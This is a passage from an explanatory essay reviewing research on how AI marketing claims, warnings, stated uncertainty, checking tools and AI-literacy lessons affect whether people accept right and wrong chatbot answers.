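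2. The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people had tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) states that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran many of the checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product. No one has to rely on Claude's output to accept the result, because the programs that accept or reject a proof are not language models, and other people ran them too.

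These checks cover only the proof. The account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A critic who failed to reproduce a result from "Sparks" had not shown that the result was wrong, whereas a checker could have rejected Alpöge's proof over a single invalid step. Few claims about chatbots can be checked as strictly as a proof. But a company can name the exact version it tested and publish the questions and instructions so that other people can repeat the test, as Martínez did with the multiple-choice section of the bar exam.

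### Whether such claims change what people believe

Critics often assume that exaggerated claims make the public trust chatbots too much. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued that touting systems as highly intelligent encourages people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed. This is plausible, but Ringer was giving an opinion on "Sparks", not reporting a measurement.

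The best way to test the idea is to describe the same system in different ways. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot. Beforehand, they told some that it had caring motives, some that its motives were manipulative and the rest that it had none. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who saw the chatbot as caring also rated it as more trustworthy and effective.

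So a description of a sentence or two can change how people see a chatbot. However, the higher ratings came from people who believed the chatbot was caring, and some of them may have come to believe this because the conversation went well. The descriptions were also about the chatbot's motives, and people who think a chatbot means well may still doubt that it knows the right answer.

Other experiments have looked for a placebo effect, in which people benefit from a treatment that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. Some participants thought an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them, although no AI was involved. They expected to do better, and afterwards still believed they had. In a 2024 study with a letter-recognition task, Kloft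 and colleagues told some participants that an AI would make their performance worse, but these participants still expected to do better. If people already have firm expectations of anything called AI, one company's description may add little to them.

Li and Aral came closest to testing a company's claims. They gave participants a favourable explanation of Google's AI search, which raised trust among those new to generative AI but did not raise average trust.

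In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, and attributed the predictions to an AI, astrology or a personality test. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI's, and the personality test's about as valid as the AI's. Whether a prediction was flattering mattered more, since people who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points lower than people who received positive ones.

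People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but the same people rated all three sources on the same scales, so some people's habit of giving high ratings could produce much of the correlation. The experiment also didn't vary how the AI was described, so it doesn't test the assumption in the paper's introduction that company claims distort public understanding.

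Companies seem to influence what the news covers. In a study for the Reuters Institute, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 British news articles about AI from 2018 and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The articles predate ChatGPT, and counting them can't show what readers believed.

In Quinnipiac's polls, Americans' trust in information from AI was about the same in April 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 launched between the two polls, so the "PhD-level" claim can't have caused a large and lasting rise in trust unless something else cancelled it out. This is a rough check, and the claim may still have affected some people, or raised their opinion of AI's intelligence without making them trust its answers more.

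It is therefore mostly an assumption that company claims lead the public to trust chatbots too much. To test it, researchers could describe a chatbot to half of the participants as a PhD-level expert and to the rest as a program that answers questions, then show everyone the same ten answers, two of them wrong. The results would show whether the grander description raises trust, and whether it raises trust in the wrong answers as much as in the right ones.

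### Calling an AI a scientist

Some companies make a claim about a system through its name before anyone has tested it. The Japanese company Sakana AI called a research system "The AI Scientist" in 2024, and Google announced an "AI co-scientist" in 2025. Other companies describe their products as colleagues.

Freire and colleagues object to human-like terms because using them can presuppose that a language model understands, which is in dispute. They argue that people who think of a model as an assistant, companion or agent readily expect of it everything they expect of a person in that role. They suggest "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence but whose purposes come from the people who build and use it.

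The counterargument is that "tool" now understates what some systems do. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard writes that language models are solving hard problems that humans could not. If a person had made Claude's suggestion for the Riemann proof, people would readily call them a mathematician.

Both sides have a point, because "scientist" describes both a kind of work and a position of responsibility. AI systems now do some of the work. But a language model has no career to lose if it invents results, so its results need some other safeguard, such as a proof checker or a repeated experiment. People in 24 countries found nonsense more credible when it was attributed to a scientist than to a guru, so calling a chatbot a scientist may lead people to trust it more than they should, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. Writers can avoid this problem by describing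 what the system did. "Claude suggested a key step in a proof that other programs then checked" gives Claude full credit without implying that its answers on other subjects, such as rice, are reliable.

### Rules on exaggerated claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising whether or not the product uses AI. Companies must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

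In September 2024 the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the order became final in February 2025. A good bar exam score for the underlying model would have been weak evidence that the service matched a lawyer, because customers were paying for it to draft legal documents.

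In a second case, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might hold back AI. The Rytr case was about what users could do with the product rather than exaggerated claims about it, so the decision left the DoNotPay and Workado orders in place. FTC orders normally last 20 years.

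British law allows larger penalties. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

Vague claims are harder to challenge legally than precise ones because American law generally tolerates "puffery", meaning boasts that no reasonable customer would take as fact. A test can disprove a factual claim such as "98% accurate". But "like talking to a PhD-level expert" partly describes how a conversation feels, so a company could defend it as puffery even if many customers took it literally.

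## Warnings, stated uncertainty and checking tools

When a cook reads a chatbot's answer that rice keeps for ten days, a line near the answer may remind her that the chatbot can make mistakes. Developers and researchers have also tried stronger warnings, phrases such as "I'm not sure", confidence scores, coloured words, links, buttons for checking answers, and steps that slow people down. Unlike fines for companies that exaggerate what their products can do, these measures reach people while they are deciding what to believe.

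The best test of such a remedy is whether people reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Microsoft (2024) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Trials that count right and wrong answers separately usually make the AI wrong about half the time, to provide enough mistakes to study. Rejecting answers therefore does less harm in these trials than it would with a good chatbot in 2026.

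### The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

In January 2026, ChatGPT's notice read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." A blanket warning like this doesn't identify which answers to doubt, but it may lead users to examine all of them more carefully.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment with 400 American online workers that included a similar notice. Each worker answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of objects, such as jellybeans, in two pictures. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and could change their answers. For a quarter of the workers, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The researchers left out cases where a worker's first answer already matched the advice, since the worker then had nothing to decide.

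On the logic questions, workers who saw no notice switched to right advice 66% of the time and to wrong advice 56% of the time. With the notice, the figures were 71% and 44%. The notice was the only one of the experiment's three remedies that clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04), and it did not clearly improve it on the picture questions. The researchers made many comparisons, so one result with this p-value is only modest evidence.

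The notice didn't clearly increase the number of correct final answers either. Workers had got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own, so those who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer.

Each worker saw the notice at most four times in a ten-minute experiment, while a regular ChatGPT user sees one every day. The researchers acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The experiment was too short to show whether a notice still works after a year.

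In a German experiment from October 2023, 508 adults read a chatbot's conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer made no significant difference to how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. Everything in the conversation was correct, so it was good that the disclaimer didn't reduce trust, but the experiment can't show whether it would have protected people from a mistake.

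### Warnings about hallucination

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a more specific warning on 419 Americans. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers, of which six were correct, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. For example, something described as white in the correct answer became pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

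| Answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning was the same for every answer, yet it lowered only the ratings of false ones. This is a better result than in the earlier worked example, where a blanket warning made the reader reject right answers too. Perhaps the warned participants read more carefully and noticed more oddities, which would explain why the warning helped most with obvious inventions. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to make things up as a game, so many of the false answers contained something odd. But an error like "ten days" for rice doesn't look odd to someone who doesn't know the right number.

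The warning's effect was also small. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as spotting a false answer, participants spotted 25% of the subtle inventions without the warning and 32% with it. For obvious inventions, the share rose from 48% to 57%. Warned participants clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they were no less likely to click "like" or "share".

### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot can also express doubt within the answer, and its wording greatly affects whether people rely on that answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure"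 and "fairly sure" could be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that.

As Steyvers and colleagues' results for reworded explanations suggest, wording this powerful is most useful when it matches the model's own confidence.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One group saw these answers with no expression of doubt. In two other groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other.

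The next table compares answers with and without doubt within each of those two groups.

| Group | Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | No doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First person | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | No doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal | "There is uncertainty, but it seems..." | 83.1% | 52.0% |

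First-person doubt led to a 3-point loss on right answers and a gain of about 8 points on wrong ones. Impersonal doubt led to a larger gain on wrong answers, 15 points, but also a 12-point loss on right ones. Overall, people in the first-person group got 72.8% of questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no doubt. The impersonal group got 67.9%, which was not clearly better than the group that saw no doubt. All these figures have wide margins of error, and the comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory.

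The result is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It seems to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. Preliminary results from another experiment fit this explanation. Stated doubt made people check citations more often and accept fewer answers whose citations didn't match, but it had little effect when the citations did match.

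Random doubt would be less useful with a more accurate chatbot. If 80% of the chatbot's answers were right and the figures in the table stayed the same, first-person doubt would slightly reduce people's share of correct decisions, from 82.5% to 81.8%. First-person doubt lowers that share by 3.0 points when the chatbot is right and raises it by 8.4 points when it is wrong, so it would break even if about 74% of the answers were right. For impersonal doubt, the break-even point is about 57%. It would be better for a chatbot to express doubt only when it has some reason to doubt its answer.

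Developers may hesitate to have a system express doubt, because doubt can make a product less attractive. People who saw first-person doubt rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no doubt.

### Confidence shown as a number, a diagram or a colour

A chatbot can show uncertainty as a score instead of in words. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical jobs. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. A quarter saw only the model's answers. The others also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with a separate score for each argument for or against the answer, or red shading that was darker on words with higher uncertainty.

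| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Coloured words made people accept about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so they increased reliance without improving judgement. With a single score, people appeared to accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones than with no score, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's table gives slightly different figures, including 47.2% instead of 51.7% for wrong answers with no display, but these don't show a benefit from the displays either.

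The scores themselves may be the cause. Models are often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good scores because they wanted to test the methods as they are. The colours have a further weakness because they are based on the probability of each word. If the model could have written "lasts" as easily as "keeps", the colours may mark "keeps" as uncertain although nothing is wrong with the sentence. The model may also give the "ten" in "ten days" a high probability even if the number is wrong.

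People who saw the diagram searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw only the answer, and they opened fewer links. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But accuracy neither rose nor clearly fell, so the diagram may have saved people some effort without helping them find mistakes.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* used red and pink to mark the words GPT-4o had been unsure of, which had the opposite effect on acceptance. On the logic questions, workers followed 38% of the wrong advice when it was coloured, down from 56%. They also followed less of the right advice, 52% compared with 66%, although that drop could be chance. They rated the coloured advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

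One possible reason for the difference is that these workers had given their own answers before they saw the colours, and could rely on those. The tasks also differed. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange highlighting of disputed statements lowered trust, which suggests that colours marking evidence against a claim can make people cautious. No one can yet predict whether colouring an answer will raise or lower trust in it.

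### Answers that contradict themselves

A reader can sometimes compare several answers to find uncertainty that no score shows. If the cook asks her question three times and gets four days, four days and ten days, she knows at least one answer is wrong. If the chatbot gave ten days every time, she still wouldn't know whether that was right.

A single answer can also contradict itself. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would mean that roughly half of South Americans live in Brazil.

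People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Contradictions removed the extra trust that explanations had created, but most people still missed or ignored them.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so people may have doubted those three answers for some other reason. None of the right explanations contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of one. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would help readers who wouldn't compare 213 with 430 themselves.

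### Links as a checking tool

The same experiment also varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

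Adding links to an answer without an explanation made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Few other remedies have done both. Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers, and links helped less when an explanation was present. In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

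Unlike the earlier experiments on citations, this one measured whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links helped them do so, but all the links were real and relevant, and most led to accurate pages.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, although each had links on four questions. The links may still have helped some of those 189, for instance if a web address showed where the information came from.

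### Friendly chatbots and a button for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a button for checking answers can protect people from false information from a friendly chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

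The researchers randomly varied two things. The assistant's tone was either highly conversational or less so, and there were four checking options:

- no way to check the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- a button that people had to click before they could continue;
- a button that people could click if they wanted to.

The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. The two tones and four options made eight groups of about 60 people each.

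People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker negative machine heuristic, which is the assumption that a machine can't make subjective judgements. People are less inclined to assume this about a conversational assistant because it seems less like a machine. For the cook, an opening like "Great question! Leftover rice can be tricky" may make the ten-day answer more convincing.

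The warning icon alone didn't lower trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they could. Sundar called the option to verify "a useful antidote" to the chatbot's persuasiveness in conversation.

### Why people who click are a poor comparison

People who click an optional button may differ from people who don't. Suppose researchers show a group of people a false claim along with such a button. Half of them already doubt the claim and would rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the others would rate it at 5. If only the doubters click, and clicking changes nobody's mind, those who clicked will still rate the claim two points lower than those who didn't.

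A fair test compares everyone who was offered the button, including people who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't. The researchers assign people to these groups at random, so each group should contain about the same share of doubters. In the example, both groups would average 4, which correctly shows that the button had no effect.

If clicking lowered the doubters' ratings from 3 to 2, the group with the button would average 3.5. The difference between the groups would be half a point, and since half the people clicked, the effect on each person who clicked would be 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or a drop of one point. This calculation assumes the button doesn't affect people who ignore it. That may be false, because a button marked "verify" could make a chatbot look more trustworthy even to people who never click it.

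The simplest fair test in Liao and Sundar's design would compare people who had to click with people who had no way to check, since nobody in either group chose whether to click. McVerry reports that people who could verify the information were more sceptical, which suggests a real effect, but gives no averages for the four options. Trust fell only among those who clicked, but without those averages it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the button and how much to the kind of person who uses it.

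In the experiment with links, the apparent benefit of links depends on the comparison used. When Theta was wrong, people rejected its answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they had links but opened none, a difference of 13 points. Comparing all the wrong answers that came with links to all those that came without is better evidence. People rejected about 27% of the first group and 20% of the second, a difference of 8 points in favour of links.

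Liao and Sundar's assistant also gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons helped people tell true information from false. To test that, researchers would have to include true health claims and see whether checking raised trust in them, or at least didn't lower it.

### Steps that make people think first

Researchers call a step that interrupts people before they accept advice a cognitive forcing function. One example is making people click a button before continuing, and another is leaving the conclusion out of the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, some workers saw an argument for an answer but not the answer. On a logic question, they had to work out which option the argument supported, and on a picture question, they had to do the last step of the calculation.

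On the logic questions, this reduced the share of wrong advice that workers followed from 56% to 37%. The share of right advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 58%, but that drop could be due to chance. The drop in good advice followed was clearer on the picture questions. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, workers followed 57% of bad advice instead of 85%, but also only 67% of good advice instead of 91%. Some of them probably decided that the advice wasn't worth the arithmetic. The time they spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, nearly doubled.

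The kind of thinking a step prompts also seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several steps for people using AI to plan and draft a piece of writing. People missed errors most often after "what if" prompts and least often after prompts about the plan's assumptions. The difference was modest, and no other pair of steps differed clearly on this measure. Questions about assumptions direct attention to what the AI has already written, which may be why they work better than imagining alternatives.

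The cook can take a simpler step, without new software, by guessing how long rice keeps before she reads the chatbot's answer. If she guesses three days and the chatbot gives ten, she has a reason to look the number up. Every worker in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered before seeing the advice, so that experiment can't show how much this habit helps.

### Results for each remedy

Each pair of percentages in the table shows the share of answers people accepted without the remedy and then with it. The trials used different questions and counted acceptance differently, so the sizes of the changes shouldn't be compared across rows.

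| Remedy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | 66% → 71% on logic questions | 56% → 44% on logic questions | No clear benefit on picture questions; long-term effect not measured |
| Hallucination warning | Rating 3.98 → 4.00 out of 5 | Rating 3.29 → 3.13 (subtle) and 2.56 → 2.30 (obvious) | Readers still miss most subtle errors |
| First-person doubt | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | People are less willing to use the chatbot |
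| Impersonal doubt | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | Costs almost as many points on right answers as it gains on wrong ones |
| One confidence score | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | The model is often confident when wrong |
| Diagram of arguments with scores | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | People check other sources less |
| Coloured words | 83% → 89% (medical), 66% → 52% (logic) | 52% → 57% (medical), 56% → 38% (logic) | Opposite effects in two experiments |
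| Visible contradiction | Not measured | 83% → 70% | Only three questions, and a wrong answer can be consistent |
| Links to good sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | Most people don't open them, and real links may be bad |
| Warning icon | Not measured | No fall in trust | Easy to ignore |
| Checking button | Not measured | Trust fell among people who clicked; size not reported | People who click may already be more sceptical |
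| Conclusion left out | 66% → 58% on logic questions | 56% → 37% on logic questions | Extra work makes some people ignore good advice |

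## Explaining and teaching how chatbots work

The cook sees a warning or a checking button while she is reading an answer, but she can read an explanation of how chatbots work before she asks one anything, which may be a better time. Microsoft cites research in which people formed their ideas of how a generative AI system works early on, and those ideas had long-term effects.

### Autocomplete, search engine, tool or companion

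Most short explanations compare a chatbot with something familiar. Each of the usual comparisons is partly right.

| Comparison | What it gets right about chatbots in 2026 | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | A chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, and a fluent sentence can be false | The autocomplete on a phone can't search the web or prove a theorem |
| Search engine | Many chatbots search the web for some answers | A chatbot writes a new text, which may not match the pages it found, and sometimes it doesn't search |
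| Library | Its training text included a vast amount of human writing | It doesn't keep those texts on shelves and fetch them, and libraries don't invent books |
| Tool | People build it and use it for their own purposes | Most tools do a few things predictably, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow |
| Companion | It can hold a long conversation and respond to personal details | A friendly reply isn't evidence that it cares about the user or has the facts right |

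"Search engine" and "library" are probably the comparisons most likely to stop people checking a chatbot's answers. *Where Information Comes From*, by the news and technology research centre CNTI, reports interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week. Many said chatbots "think" or "read", and the interviewees largely assumed that an answer matched the pages it linked to. One called chatbots "nothing but a library". Another saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". CNTI chose its interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

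A more useful explanation for the cook would be that a chatbot writes answers in its own words, sometimes after searching the web, and that an answer can differ from the page it links to. This explanation is longer than "it's like a search engine", but it gives her a reason to open the link.

### Corrections that mislead

In a 2025 survey, nearly half of Americans said that chatbots look up their answers. A popular correction is that a chatbot "only predicts the next word". The part about prediction is roughly true, but "only" misleadingly suggests that the process limits what the system can do. Novelists also write one word after another, and they can still produce plots. Claude worked one token at a time when it helped to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

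The slogan also doesn't help the cook decide which answers to doubt, because the same process produced the right answer about cheese and the wrong one about rice. If she takes the slogan to mean that every answer is a guess, she may reject both.

CNTI makes a similar correction when it tells readers that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, "not based on reasoning". Whether a language model reasons depends partly on what the word means, but the correction is a poor guide to what chatbots can do. In late 2026, they tend to do well at logic puzzles and to be unreliable when they repeat facts, roughly the opposite of what someone who took the correction literally would expect.

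An accurate correction of a misconception about chatbots can go out of date. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) wrote a test of students' knowledge in which some wrong options reflected the belief that chatbots simply search the web. A teacher who reused the test today might mark down a student who had noticed that her chatbot does search the web.

It is safer to explain how a chatbot works separately from how well it performs. A teacher could say that a chatbot builds its reply by predicting one piece of text after another, that this process has produced both valid proofs and invented court cases, and that the way to find out how well it does a task is to test it on that task.

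### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested how much descriptions of language models affect what people believe about them. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented language models as machines with inner workings, another as tools for particular tasks and the third as possible companions. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

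People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were about half a point higher for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), though they still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

Trust in the models' answers followed a different pattern. It was highest among people who had watched the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest among those who had watched the companion video, at 4.31. People who saw no video were in between, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. Either way, avoiding human-like language may not make readers more cautious.

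Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings, although the videos didn't all lead them to the same view. Students may therefore tell a teacher that they feel surer about chatbots after a lesson, whatever the lesson taught.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants and showed the videos to all but one group. Everyone then answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from Theta, the fictional assistant from the earlier experiment with links, which was again right half the time. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group.

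The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions within a response. Overall, people agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% among those who had watched the machine video. Noticing contradictions is a good habit, but it couldn't help people identify the right answers here, because the researchers had put contradictions into equal numbers of right and wrong responses.

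Using the assistant, Theta, partly undid the effect of the companion video. People who had watched the video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 if they had. The tool group's ratings fell similarly, from 5.33 to 4.79.

Unlike these questions, many writing tasks have no right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that describing an AI by its values made people rely on it less when writing. Less reliance isn't necessarily better for such tasks, since there may be no mistake to avoid.

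### Reading about ChatGPT's limits

A lesson can give people more knowledge without improving their decisions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their final year of high school. Each puzzle came with a ChatGPT solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 17 students read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read a longer text, which explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. The longer text took about three and a half minutes more to read than the introduction.

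| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Felt better informed about how ChatGPT works (out of 4) | 2.77 | 3.37 |
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |

The longer text acted much like a blanket warning, in that students accepted fewer of ChatGPT's solutions, both right and wrong, than after the short introduction. The small fall in wrong solutions accepted could easily be chance, but the larger fall in right ones probably wasn't (p = 0.025). Overall, students made the correct choice about ChatGPT's solution 62% of the time after the short introduction and 57% after the longer text. If 80% of the solutions had been right and students had accepted the same shares of right and wrong ones, the figures would have been 74% and 61%.

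The study had only 36 students, so another trial could give a different result. The researchers also excluded five people who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, so the two groups may no longer have been quite alike. Still, the students clearly needed help, since about half of them accepted a ChatGPT solution that gave an object a weight of −200 grams.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice. Both used simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT. In Chiang and Yin's trial, the text warned that the AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. This told people when to be careful, which may be why it worked better than a general list of faults. In Morrill and Noetel's trial, a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice.

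### Workshops and role-play

Practice with chatbots may work better than reading about them. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good response, judging the response and trying again.

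Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these lacked information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
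| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils who had attended were also better at judging whether the chatbot's responses were correct. Their self-reported trust in AI and similar attitudes hardly changed, so a questionnaire would not have measured most of the benefit. This fits the argument in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) that AI literacy changes how students use chatbots rather than how much they use them.

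The evidence has two main weaknesses. Classes attended according to the timetable rather than at random, so some of the difference may have existed before the workshop. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, which the cook needs to do because she can get the answer "ten days" even when her question about rice is clear.

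Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people play the part of a language model in training by guessing the next token, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that human raters would score highest. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 American participants then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to a real charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels, some marked as featured.

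Participants who had done the role-play rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. If the chatbot had persuaded 50 out of 100 people in the video group, it would have persuaded about 37 out of 100 after the role-play. Given the margin of error, the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Lower trust can't explain this difference, because trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. It is also unclear whether the role-play improved people's judgement. It is sensible to resist a demand for money with no cause, but giving to a real charity is a matter of choice. Among people who paid, those in the role-play group gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that named no cause ($43 against $61). These figures are encouraging, but they exclude everyone who paid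 nothing.

The trial with pupils measured the effect after two days, the longest delay in any of these trials. The others measured it in the same session, so none of these trials can show whether a lesson still helps months later.

### Practice with failures and warnings about persuasion

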